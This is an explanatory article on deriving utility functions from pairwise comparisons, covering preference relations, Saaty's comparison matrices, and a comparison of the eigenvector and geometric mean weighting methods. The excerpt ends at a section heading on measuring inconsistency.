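# Building a utility function from choices and stated judgements: pairwise comparison matrices and perturbation models of inconsistency

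## When do pairwise comparisons define a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options a person likes more. Economists use such functions to predict what people will buy or how they will travel, and decision analysts use them to help clients choose among hospital sites or job offers. Analysts can't observe utility directly, so they have to infer it, and comparisons of two options at a time are among the easiest data to collect. However, a utility function can't always represent a list of such comparisons. For example, no three numbers fit the answers of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

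The comparisons come from revealed or stated preferences. An analyst infers a revealed preference from what someone actually chose. A stated preference is what someone reports in answer to a question, including a question about a hypothetical choice. Bierlaire's *Choice data* gives supermarket scanner data as an example of revealed preference. The till records which brand of coffee a shopper buys when the shop also stocks another. The example of stated preference is the Swissmetro, an underground railway that existed only as a plan, so travellers could only say whether they would take it.

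People usually give something up when they make a choice, while they often give up nothing when they answer a survey. But choices only show preferences among the options available. People also have preferences over things they cannot choose between, such as winning a particular prize in a lottery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions asking people as one way to learn about these. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the answers. Some treat them as behaviour, like choices, and others as reports from people with privileged access to their own minds.

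The formal study of pairwise comparison began in psychology. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to place handwriting specimens, children's drawings and lifted weights on a scale, using only judgements that one specimen was better or heavier than another. The same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and Thurstone used this variation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* to measure distance on the scale. The more evenly the judgements split, the closer together the two specimens lie. In *The Measurement of Value* Thurstone later described the unit as "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency. In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977), the operations researcher Thomas Saaty asked people to judge how many times one item outweighs another, not just which is better,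 and computed weights from the table of answers. This became the core of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which managers widely use for decisions with several criteria.

### Preference relations and the numbers that represent them

The *Preferences* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as a person preferring X to Y. A preference relation collects these evaluations for a set of options, using "at least as good as" as the basic comparison. A person strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y but not the other way round, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

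Whether pairwise comparisons define a utility function depends mainly on whether the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the person considers X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, they also consider X at least as good as Z.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measurement for decisions with multiple criteria, states that a preference relation on a finite or countably infinite set has a utility function if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. A utility function u assigns numbers to options so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X is at least as good as Y. Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. To see that they are sufficient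 for a finite set, let u(X) be the number of options, including X, that X is at least as good as. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so u(X) ≥ u(Y). If X is strictly better than Y, then X's count also includes X itself, which Y's does not, so u(X) > u(Y).

The counting argument shows that every complete and transitive relation on a finite set has a utility function that represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mistakenly allows for exceptions. The usual example of a complete and transitive relation with no utility function is a lexicographic preference, which needs an uncountable set. It ranks pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

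Either condition can fail in practice. In the entry's example for completeness, someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Its example for transitivity is a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

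A cycle of strict preferences is more serious, and the best-known argument against having one is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. She starts with A, pays for C, then for B, then for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if she will pay something for every such swap, whatever she has already paid, and a collector who notices the cycle may well stop.

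A version of the same theorem holds for revealed preference. Suppose an analyst knows what someone would pick from every subset of a finite set of options. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a complete and transitive relation to account for all the picks. First, a person who picks X from a large set must also pick X from any smaller subset that contains it. Second, if X and Y tie as picks from a small set, the person must pick both or neither from any larger set that contains the small one. Choices that meet both conditions yield a utility function, but it only ranks the options.

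### Order, differences, ratios and gambles

A ranking alone does not show how much better one option is than another. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) describe a young doctor who rates five cities as places to work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If these numbers convey only the order of her preferences, any increasing transformation of them represents that order equally well. For example, squaring them gives 10,000, 3,600, 1,600, 225 and 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

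Squaring does change the differences between scores. On the doctor's original numbers, moving from Chicago to Boston (45 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points). After squaring, it is a much smaller one. If the doctor intends the sizes of the differences to be meaningful, the analyst may change only the zero and the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Smith and Dyer call such a function a measurable value function. They also report that many economists distrust it, because a judgement that one improvement exceeds another corresponds to no choice that anyone makes. They cite the economist Mark Machina, who would answer a question about which improvement is bigger "by asking what it meant".

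Ratios also require a natural zero. Twelve metres is twice six metres because length has a natural zero, but the doctor's ratings lack one. Adding 100 to every rating leaves the differences unchanged but reduces San Francisco's rating from two and a half times that of Los Angeles to about 1.4 times. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that one can build up ratios of length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end. Nobody knows how to combine two patients' pain in a similar way, so when someone says "twice as good", the claim rests largely on that person's own sense of what "twice" means.

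Utility for gambles is different again. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive it from a person's preferences between lotteries, so that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. If 60 were Boston's utility in this sense, the doctor would be indifferent between Boston for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of San Francisco and a 40% chance of Ann Arbor. We can't tell from her ratings whether she is. She may rate Boston 60% of the way up from Ann Arbor to San Francisco but hate taking chances with her career, and so choose Boston even over a lottery with a considerably higher chance of San Francisco.

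A utility function for gambles and a function that measures strength of preference are easy to confuse because they look alike mathematically: in both, only the zero and the unit are free. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out the extra conditions under which a utility for gambles also measures strength of preference. A key condition is that the difference a person sees between two acts in one state of the world should not depend on what both acts would bring in other states.

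Experiments can test whether the utility function derived from a person's choices agrees with the one derived from their stated judgements. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, measured the utility of money in four ways, three from choices between risky prospects and one from direct judgements of strength of preference. Under expected utility, one of the choice-based measurements, which used a 2/3 chance of the better prize, differed significantly from the other three. Under prospect theory, which lets people weight probabilities more or less than their stated values, all four agreed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about choices by asking questions, but the finding is only about money and depends on giving up expected utility as the description of how people choose.

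### The comparison matrix

Saaty's kind of question is about ratios. In the standard arrangement, described in *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026), the person compares every pair among n options using set verbal expressions, which the analyst converts to the numbers 1 to 9 and their reciprocals. The answers go into a comparison matrix, a square table whose entry a_ij gives how many times as strongly the person prefers option i to option j. An entry of 1 means the person is indifferent, and an entry below 1 means they prefer j.

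Reciprocity is the condition that a_ji = 1/a_ij. For example, if option i is twice as good as option j, then j is half as good as i. Analysts usually ask about each pair once and fill in a_ji as 1/a_ij themselves, so reciprocity holds by construction.

Consistency is a stronger condition and concerns three options at a time:

a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for every i, j and k.

Brunelli (2018), in *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, illustrates it with three options. Suppose they are flats, and a tenant judges the first twice as good as the second (a12 = 2) and the second three times as good as the third (a23 = 3). Consistency then requires a13 = 6, and the full matrix is:

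| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat 1** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Flat 2** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Flat 3** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each entry in this table is the ratio of two of the positive weights 6, 3 and 1. In general, a comparison matrix is consistent exactly when there are positive weights w_i such that a_ij = w_i/w_j for every pair. If such weights exist, the matrix is consistent because the middle weight cancels in the product (w_i/w_j) × (w_j/w_k). Conversely, if the matrix is consistent, take any column k and let w_i = a_ik. Consistency gives a_ij = a_ik × a_kj, and reciprocity gives a_kj = 1/a_jk, so a_ij = w_i/w_j. In the tenant's matrix, the third column gives the weights 6, 3 and 1. Any other column would give the same weights up to a common factor, which analysts usually fix by making the weights sum to one, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

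Two further conditions are equivalent to consistency, and much of the later theory builds on them. The first is that the matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other. In the table, the top row is twice the middle row and six times the bottom one. The second is that the principal eigenvalue equals n, the number of options. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Multiplying the tenant's matrix by the weights (6, 3, 1) gives (18, 9, 3), which is three times the original vector. For a consistent matrix of any size, the factor is n because row i adds up n terms that each equal w_i.

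Saaty proved the converse, that a reciprocal matrix whose principal eigenvalue equals n must be consistent. Let w now be the principal eigenvector of any comparison matrix, let λ be its eigenvalue, and for each pair let y be the judged ratio divided by the fitted one, a_ij × w_j/w_i. Adding up the n eigenvalue equations gives

nλ = n + the sum of (y + 1/y) over all n(n−1)/2 pairs.

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. So λ is at least n, and equals n only if every judged ratio equals the fitted one.

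Logarithms are often easier to work with. Setting u_i = ln w_i turns ratios of weights into differences of utilities, so the entry for i and j becomes ln a_ij = u_i − u_j. Consistency then means that the gap from flat 1 to flat 3 equals the gap from 1 to 2 plus the gap from 2 to 3, or 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. Reciprocity means that the two entries for a pair are negatives of each other. *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses this additive form and notes that real comparison data are often less regular, as can happen when people answer in both directions.

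Brunelli replaces a13 = 6 first with 4 and then with 1/5. With 4, the tenant still ranks flat 1 above flat 2, flat 2 above flat 3, and flat 1 above flat 3. This relation is complete and transitive, so a utility function exists if it only has to represent order. But no weights reproduce all three ratios, because the other two answers imply 6 for a13. With 1/5, the tenant prefers flat 3 to flat 1 by a factor of five. The preferences then form a cycle, so no utility function can represent even their order. In natural logs, the direct answer is below the indirect one by 0.41 in the first case and by 3.40 in the second. Consistency implies transitivity, but a transitive matrix can still be badly inconsistent. In practice, most difficulties arise when no weights fit the matrix exactly but an analyst still has to compute some.

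### What consistent weights do not establish

Even perfectly consistent comparisons do not determine a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which is the kind needed for decisions under risk. Suppose the tenant's comparisons give flats 1, 2 and 3 weights of 6, 3 and 1, and the tenant can either take flat 2 for certain or toss a coin between flat 1 and flat 3. If the weights are utilities, the toss has an expected utility of 3.5, against 3 for flat 2, so the tenant should toss the coin. But the logarithms of the weights represent the same comparisons equally well. If they are the utilities, the toss has an expected utility of 0.90, against 1.10 for flat 2, so the tenant should take flat 2. The matrix gives no basis for choosing between these recommendations because none of the comparisons involved gambles. To treat the weights as utilities for gambles, an analyst needs either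 evidence from choices under risk or an argument that the extra conditions hold.

Saaty mentions the psychologist S. S. Stevens's finding that, for many sensations, people's judged ratios follow a power of the true ratio, with an exponent of about 0.3 for loudness and as high as 4 for electric shock. Suppose the tenant's judgements double the exponent, so that the answers are 4, 9 and 36 instead of 2, 3 and 6. The new matrix is just as consistent as the old one (4 × 9 = 36), but its weights are 36, 9 and 1. Consistency is therefore no evidence that the tenant has the exponent right. Utilities in log form are less affected, because a change of exponent multiplies them all by the same number and so preserves the comparison of differences.

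Researchers also disagree about what people are comparing. *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* argues that the comparisons make sense only as comparisons of preference differences. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement* traces Saaty's method to the ratio scales of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, and points to known problems with the classical versions of those scales.

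### How many comparisons to ask for

If the tenant were sure to be consistent, the third question would be unnecessary, because the answers 2 and 3 already imply the 6. In general, n−1 comparisons of n options are enough if they form a spanning tree, meaning that they link all the options without closing a loop. With four options, comparing option 1 with option 2, 2 with 3, and 1 with 3 is not enough, because it leaves out the fourth. Comparing one option with each of the others always works, so a single row of a consistent matrix determines the rest.

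Yet the Analytic Hierarchy Process asks for all n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which for ten options means 45 questions when 9 would be enough. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who developed a rival approach to decisions with several attributes, also saw merit in asking more questions than necessary, "fully expecting that the set of responses would be inconsistent in practice", in a passage that Brunelli quotes. The extra answers make the weights more robust to mistakes. Suppose the tenant meant to say 3 but said 2 when comparing flats 1 and 2. With only two answers, the slip distorts the weights and nothing contradicts it. A third answer at least reveals the conflict, and in a larger matrix each comparison can be checked against many indirect ones made through other options. Saaty adds that the larger the matrix, the less a few errors, even large ones, disturb the weights.

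The extra questions make contradictory answers possible, and both camps accept this. Saaty accepted that "people's feelings and preferences remain inconsistent and intransitive" despite their best efforts. But some of the contradictions come from the answer scale. Someone who judges one flat 5 times as good as a second, and the second 4 times as good as a third, would need to answer 20 for the remaining pair to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9. Someone whose other answers imply a ratio of 1.5 has to choose between 1 and 2. *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* identifies both the upper limit and the coarse steps as sources of undesirable effects.

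An analyst who finds a contradiction can ask the person to reconsider, and the revised answers will often be more consistent. Saaty cautioned that better consistency means the judgements are closer to being logically related than to being random, but does not mean the weights are closer to the truth.

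## How is one set of weights computed from an inconsistent matrix?

The tenant's answers of 2 and 3 imply that flat 1 is six times as good as flat 3, but the tenant judges it four times as good. To compute weights, an analyst must decide how far to depart from each answer. The Analytic Hierarchy Process does this with the eigenvector method. The main alternative is the geometric mean method.

### The eigenvector method

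Multiplying a consistent matrix A by its weights w stretches them by a factor of n, the number of options. The eigenvector method keeps this equation when the matrix is inconsistent, but replaces n with the largest eigenvalue λ:

Aw = λw.

For option i, the equation reads λw_i = a_i1 w_1 + a_i2 w_2 + … + a_in w_n. Each term on the right is an estimate of option i's weight. If option j has weight w_j, and i is a_ij times as good, then i should have weight a_ij w_j. The eigenvector method makes each option's weight proportional to the average of these n estimates. This works for any matrix of positive numbers because, by a theorem of the mathematician Oskar Perron, the largest eigenvalue is positive, and its eigenvector has only positive entries and is unique up to a common factor.

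The analyst can find the weights by starting with equal values, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the result to sum to one, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. For the tenant, the first round gives row sums of 7, 4.5 and 1.58, which rescale to 0.535, 0.344 and 0.121. The second round gives 0.560, 0.319 and 0.121, and the weights soon settle at 0.558, 0.320 and 0.122. The eigenvalue is 3.018, slightly above the 3 of a consistent three-by-three matrix.

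Each round brings in longer chains of comparisons. Multiplying the matrix by itself, for example, gives an entry for flats 1 and 3 of

1×4 + 2×3 + 4×1 = 14.

The direct answer of 4 appears twice in this sum, and the indirect answer of 6, through flat 2, appears once, so the average of the three terms is 4.67. Higher powers of the matrix add chains with more steps, and the ratio of the final weights is 4.58.

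### The geometric mean method

The geometric mean method looks for the utilities that come closest to the answers in log form. If u_i is the utility of option i, the misfit for a pair is the difference between ln a_ij and u_i − u_j, and the method minimises the sum over all pairs of

(ln a_ij − u_i + u_j)².

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each u_i is zero, so the misfits in each row must add up to zero. This gives

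n u_i = (ln a_i1 + … + ln a_in) + (u_1 + … + u_n).

Only differences between utilities matter, so the analyst can choose them to sum to zero, and the last bracket disappears. Each utility is then the average of the logarithms in its row. Undoing the logarithms gives the weight

w_i = (a_i1 × a_i2 × … × a_in)^(1/n),

which is the geometric mean of the row. Squared errors in logs are a natural thing to minimise if every answer carries a random error of the same typical size in log form.

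The entries in the tenant's three rows multiply to 8, 1.5 and 1/12. The cube roots of these products are 2, 1.145 and 0.437. Dividing each root by their sum gives 0.558, 0.320 and 0.122, the same weights as before.

| Comparison | Tenant's answer | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 to flat 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Flat 2 to flat 3 | 3 | 2.62 |
| Flat 1 to flat 3 | 4 | 4.58 |

The indirect answer of 6 is 1.5 times the direct answer of 4. The method spreads this discrepancy evenly, so each answer is off by a factor of the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.145.

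The geometric mean and eigenvector methods always give the same weights for three options. With the geometric mean weights, each row of the matrix gives one exact estimate of its option's weight, one that is too high by some factor r and one that is too low by the same factor. These estimates add up to (1 + r + 1/r) times the option's weight, which is the eigenvector equation with λ = 1 + r + 1/r.

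With four options, the eigenvector and geometric mean weights can differ. *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (Csató, 2017) gives an example in which option 1 is judged eight times as good as option 4 and all other pairs are judged equal. The eigenvector weights are 0.427, 0.218, 0.218 and 0.137, while the geometric mean weights are 0.393, 0.234, 0.234 and 0.139. The eigenvector method gives option 1 more weight because it averages the estimates arithmetically, and one large ratio raises an arithmetic mean more than a geometric one.

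### Missing comparisons

People often leave out some comparisons, and sometimes the data never existed. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (Bozóki and Tsyganok, 2017) mentions a matrix for the 149 teams at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, where most pairs of teams never met.

Least squares can cope with gaps by adding up the squared misfits for the known pairs only. It helps to draw a graph with a point for each option and a line for each known comparison. Setting the derivatives to zero now gives

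u_i = the average of (u_k + ln a_ik) over all options k with a line to i.

Each option gives one such linear equation. The equations have a unique solution, up to a constant added to every utility, if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons links every pair of options. If the graph has two separate pieces, the analyst could double all the weights in one piece without affecting the fit to any known comparison. *A lexicographically optimal completion for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries* (Ágoston and Csató, 2023) says that options without a path between them have no common scale.

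One of their examples has four options and four answers: a12 = 2, a23 = 1, a34 = 1 and a24 = 8. Nobody has compared option 1 with option 3 or 4. Options 2, 3 and 4 form an inconsistent triad, to which least squares gives weights of 2, 1 and 1/2. Option 1 appears only in a12, which no other answer contradicts, so its weight is 4, twice that of option 2. The weights then imply values of 4 and 8 for the two missing comparisons.

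The eigenvector method needs a full matrix, so the analyst first fills in the missing entries with values that minimize the largest eigenvalue. These values are also unique exactly when the graph is connected.

Both approaches can contradict preferences that contain no cycles. *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* (Csató, 2023) considers the case where people say only which option they prefer and the analyst enters the same number for every preference. The smallest example of a contradiction for least squares has seven options and 11 comparisons. Option 1 beats options 2, 6 and 7 and loses to none, yet least squares ranks it second, behind option 2. This happens because options 6 and 7 do badly in their other comparisons, and least squares treats each entry as a measurement, so it places option 1 close to them.

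Ágoston and Csató instead fill the gaps by making the worst triad as consistent as possible, then the next worst, and so on. Csató proves that either weighting method then respects every stated preference, provided the matrix uses a single number for all preferences. Csató leaves different strengths of preference to later work.

### One set of weights for every spanning tree

Because a spanning tree of comparisons has no loops, exactly one set of weights fits it. The tenant's three answers contain three such trees, each leaving out one answer. Scaled so that flat 3 has a weight of 1, they give:

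| Answers used | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 4.58 | 2.62 | 1 |

The last row is the least-squares answer again. Lundy, Siraj and Greco proved in 2017 that the geometric mean of the weights from all spanning trees always equals the least-squares weights for a complete matrix, and Bozóki and Tsyganok extended the result to any connected matrix with gaps. Their proof pairs up trees. A tree that omits the comparison of i and k still implies a value for it, through a chain of comparisons that starts with i and some other option j. Replacing the comparison of i and j with that of i and k gives a second tree. In logs, the first tree's implied value for i and k plus the second tree's implied value for i and j equals the sum of the two stated values. The differences between implied and stated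 values for i's comparisons therefore cancel when averaged over all trees.

The theorem justifies the geometric mean method without using squared errors. The method is equivalent to computing weights from every minimal set of answers that could determine them, then averaging the results with equal weight on each set. Computing the weights this way is impractical because each minimal set is a spanning tree, and a complete matrix has n^(n−2) spanning trees, or 100 million for ten options.

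Greco, Siraj and Lundy, in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, argue that averaging discards useful information. They treat each tree as a coherent point of view that the person may hold, and calculate the share of trees in which each option comes out ahead. Instead of listing every tree, they sample trees using a random walk on the graph that makes every tree equally likely. Estimating a share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes 16,641 draws, however many trees there are. The procedure also works when comparisons are missing, as long as the graph is connected.

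In an example of Saaty's, parents choose among three schools using six criteria. Picking one tree from each of the seven matrices gives 944,784 combinations. The geometric mean method scores school B at 0.38, school A at 0.37 and school C at 0.25. But school A beats school B in 51% of the combinations, so the parents' answers hardly distinguish the two. School C comes last in 80% of the combinations. In a second example, about telecommunications for rural areas, satellite scores slightly higher than microwave, but microwave beats it in 51% of the sampled combinations.

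The shares are most useful when the answers form a cycle. If the tenant prefers flat 3 to flat 1 by a factor of five, rather than flat 1 to flat 3 by a factor of four, both methods give weights of 0.240, 0.373 and 0.387. These rank flat 3 first and flat 1 last, which contradicts two of the three answers, although some rankings contradict only one. The weights deserve little trust, since each flat comes first in exactly one of the three trees.

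The shares that Greco and colleagues call probabilities are not the probabilities that the person prefers one option to another. The trees overlap heavily. Each comparison in a complete matrix of n options appears in a fraction 2/n of them, so with six options one mistaken answer affects a third of the trees. The confidence level covers only the error from sampling trees, not the reliability of the answers.

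### Objections to the eigenvector method

If the analyst asks how many times worse one option is than another, and the person's answers match their earlier judgements exactly, the new matrix is the old one with rows and columns swapped. Its principal eigenvector measures how bad the options are, so the reciprocals of its entries should measure how good they are. The geometric mean method gives the same weights either way, because swapping rows and columns turns each row's geometric mean into its reciprocal. With four or more options, the eigenvector method can give different weights.

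Johnson, Beine and Wang noticed this in 1979. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2024) reproduces their example, which has four options. The usual calculation gives the options 18.4%, 15.2%, 43.6% and 22.7% of the weight, and the reversed calculation gives them 20.1%, 12.9%, 47.7% and 19.3%. Options 1 and 4 swap second and third place depending on how the analyst words the question.

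That matrix is very inconsistent, with a consistency ratio of 0.33. This common index is zero for a consistent matrix, and analysts usually want it below 0.1. But Csató also gives an example with a ratio of 0.078 in which the reversed calculation gives the opposite ranking of all five options. The weights there all lie between 19% and 21%, but the problem can also affect options whose weights are further apart. In another example, with a ratio just under 0.1, the usual calculation puts option 5 ahead of option 2 by 38.1% to 33.2%, while the reversed one puts option 2 ahead by 37.8% to 33.4%.

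The asymmetry also affects groups. Csató describes two people who give exactly opposite answers about four options, so their combined answers favour none. Yet the eigenvector method gives option 2 more weight than option 1 for both people, and so does any sensible average of their weights.

Csató randomly perturbed consistent matrices to produce 18 million matrices with four to nine options. When the consistency ratio was below 0.1, the geometric mean weights lay almost exactly halfway between the two sets of eigenvector weights. An analyst with no reason to prefer one wording of the question could therefore use the geometric mean as a compromise.

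A further objection to the eigenvector method is that an option can do worse after a person revises a judgement in its favour. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (Csató and Petróczy, 2021) gives an example with six options, in which raising a12 from 0.3 to 0.5 moves option 5 above option 1 and reduces option 1's share of the total weight. Option 5 benefits because the person judges it four times as good as option 1, so more weight for option 1 raises the estimate for option 5. Under the geometric mean method, raising a12 increases the geometric mean of option 1's row, lowers that of option 2's row and leaves the others unchanged, so neither failure can occur.

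Such failures are rare. Csató and Petróczy checked all 24 million matrices for four options on Saaty's scale and found none. Among random matrices for five to ten options, raising an answer by one step on the scale caused a perverse change of rank in 0.5% to 1% of matrices and a perverse change of weight in fewer than 0.1%. Nearly consistent matrices showed no perverse changes of rank. The risk of these failures is a good reason to avoid the eigenvector method for sports results, which contain many genuine upsets, but a weaker reason to avoid it for careful judgements.

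### Raising every answer to a power

The third objection is more troubling, because the problem it describes is common and can occur even when the consistency ratio is low. People's judged ratios may be related to the true ones by an unknown power, and the ranking should at least not depend on that power. The geometric mean method meets this requirement, since raising every entry to the power k multiplies every utility by k.

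Calvo and Mazurek (2026), in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, show how the eigenvector method can fail this test. In one of their examples, option 5 beats options 2, 3 and 4 but loses to option 1, and all other pairs tie. If the analyst enters 2 for each preference, option 5 comes first with 26.2% of the weight and option 1 second with 24.1%. If the analyst enters 9, option 1 comes first with 42.4% and option 5 second with 31.9%. Under the eigenvector method, a win over a strong option counts for more, and option 1's only win is over option 5. This win counts for more as the number entered for each preference increases. The geometric mean method puts option 5 first in both cases because it counts all wins equally.

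Calvo and Mazurek then generated 5,000 random patterns of preferences for each number of options. Every comparison was equally likely to be a win, a loss or a tie. They entered 2 for each preference, computed the eigenvector ranking, and checked whether it changed when they replaced the 2 with any whole number from 3 to 9.

| Options | Ranking changed | Top option changed | Ranking changed, consistency ratio below 0.1 |
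|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 10.6% | 52.3% |
| 7 | 79.6% | 12.1% | 77.6% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% | 94.2% |

These rates probably overstate the problem for real judgements, because the patterns are random, whereas a person's answers usually reflect an underlying ranking. Nine options also make 36 pairs, and a swap or broken tie in any one of them counts as a change. The figures for the top option are a better guide to how often the analyst would recommend something different, though they also come from random data. Still, the last column shows that checking the consistency ratio offers little protection against these changes.

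NASA engineers compared possible features of a space station near the Moon, and the agency's manual used 2 for every preference. Calvo and Mazurek took the first six features, for which the consistency ratio is 0.08. Replacing 2 with 6 moved a room table from fourth place to third, ahead of trash removal, and didn't change the rest of the ranking.

### Saaty's defence

Saaty (2001) argued in *Decision-Making with the AHP* that the principal eigenvector is the only acceptable source of weights. Methods such as least squares look for weights whose ratios are close to the answers. Saaty objected that closeness can be measured in infinitely many ways, that these can yield different rankings, and that a close fit to the numbers is little guide to order. In his three-option example, least squares in log form ranks option 1 first, while ordinary least squares ranks option 2 first. The example does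 not favour the eigenvector over the geometric mean, however, because both give the same weights whenever there are three options.

Saaty's argument for the eigenvector starts from the idea that one option can dominate another directly or through other options. An option's direct dominance is the sum of its row in the matrix. Its dominance in two steps is the sum of its row in the matrix squared, in three steps the matrix cubed, and so on. If the analyst rescales the sums for each number of steps and averages them over more and more steps, the result approaches the principal eigenvector. Saaty concluded that the eigenvector captures all the order in the judgements, while the rows of an inconsistent matrix capture only part of it.

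The convergence is a mathematical fact, but it does not single out Saaty's weights. Summing columns instead of rows measures how strongly the other options dominate each one, and gives the reversed weights that Johnson, Beine and Wang described. The argument also depends on adding chains together. If the analyst multiplies the answers along each chain and takes the geometric mean over all chains of a given length, the result is the geometric mean of the row, whatever the length, because reciprocity makes the later steps cancel on average. So the geometric mean method does not ignore indirect comparisons, and the dispute is about how to average ratios.

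The geometric mean has a stronger case than the arithmetic mean. Suppose someone says one day that option i is twice as good as option j, and the next day that j is twice as good as i. Together, these judgements give no reason to prefer either option. The geometric mean of the two ratios, 2 and 1/2, is 1, which correctly rates the options as equally good. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which favours whichever option the analyst put first in the ratio.

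Saaty also argued, more modestly, that a vector of weights is meaningful only if the matrix is nearly consistent, and that otherwise the analyst should ask the person to reconsider or gather more information. This requirement largely answers the objection about monotonicity. It also makes the choice of method less important, since the methods give similar weights when the matrix is nearly consistent. In the telecommunications example of Greco and colleagues, the two methods differ by no more than about 0.1 percentage points for any option. But the arguments about wording and powers still apply to matrices that pass the usual test, so near-consistency reduces the effect of these problems without giving a reason to prefer the eigenvector.

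### The axiomatic case for the geometric mean

Several authors have tried to settle the matter by listing properties that a method should have and proving that only one method has them. Csató needs only two. The first, correctness, requires a method to recover the right weights from a consistent matrix. The second requires the weights to stay the same when the analyst multiplies a_ij, a_jk and a_ki by the same positive number and adjusts their reciprocals to match. This change strengthens or weakens a cycle from i to j to k and back to i.

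Multiplying the tenant's answers 2 and 3 by 0.874 and dividing the answer 4 by it gives 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58. These are consistent, so correctness determines their weights, and the condition on triads requires the original matrix to have the same weights. For n options, at most (n−1)(n−2)/2 such steps make any matrix consistent. No step changes the product of any row, so the conditions require the weights to be the geometric means of the rows.

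The eigenvector method satisfies correctness but not the condition on triads. Csató gives an example with four options in which every pair ties except options 1 and 4, which have an entry of 8 between them. Options 2 and 3 have equal weights. Doubling the entries around the cycle from 1 to 2 to 4 and back to 1 makes the eigenvector weights 0.226 for option 2 and 0.239 for option 3. The geometric mean method still gives them equal weights.

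The condition makes sense in sports. If three players beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, the final ranking should be the same as if all three games had been draws. But Csató concedes that two answers in a triad may be accurate while the third contains the whole error, and then there is no reason to adjust all three equally. The condition is reasonable when nothing is known about where the error lies, and Csató claims only that anyone who accepts it must use the geometric mean.

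Different axioms lead to different methods. Fichtner derived the geometric mean method in 1984 from four conditions, including correctness and a requirement about powers of the matrix entries. In 1986, Fichtner replaced the requirement about powers with one about preserving rank and obtained the eigenvector method. Barzilai showed in 1997 that the geometric mean follows if each option's weight depends only on its own row, but Csató finds this premise uncomfortable. An analyst choosing between the methods therefore has to decide which axioms are acceptable.

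Neither method guarantees that the weights keep the order of the original answers. Suppose a tenant says that flat 1 is twice as good as flat 2 and twice as good as flat 3, and that flat 2 is nine times as good as flat 3. These preferences are complete and transitive, so a utility function represents their order. But the products of the matrix rows are 4, 4.5 and 1/18, and both methods put flat 2 first, with 45.6% of the weight against 43.9% for flat 1.

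This matrix is very inconsistent, but the same problem can occur when inconsistency is within acceptable limits. In *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024) study two conditions that Bana e Costa and Vansnick proposed in 2008: a preferred option should get more weight, and a stronger preference should correspond to a larger ratio of weights. Both methods can break these conditions even when the consistency ratio is below 0.1 and some other set of weights would satisfy them. Tu and colleagues instead find the sets of weights that break the conditions least often, then choose the one closest to the answers. Their approach suits an analyst who trusts people to know which flat they prefer but doubts that they know by how much.

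## How is inconsistency measured, and how much is too much?

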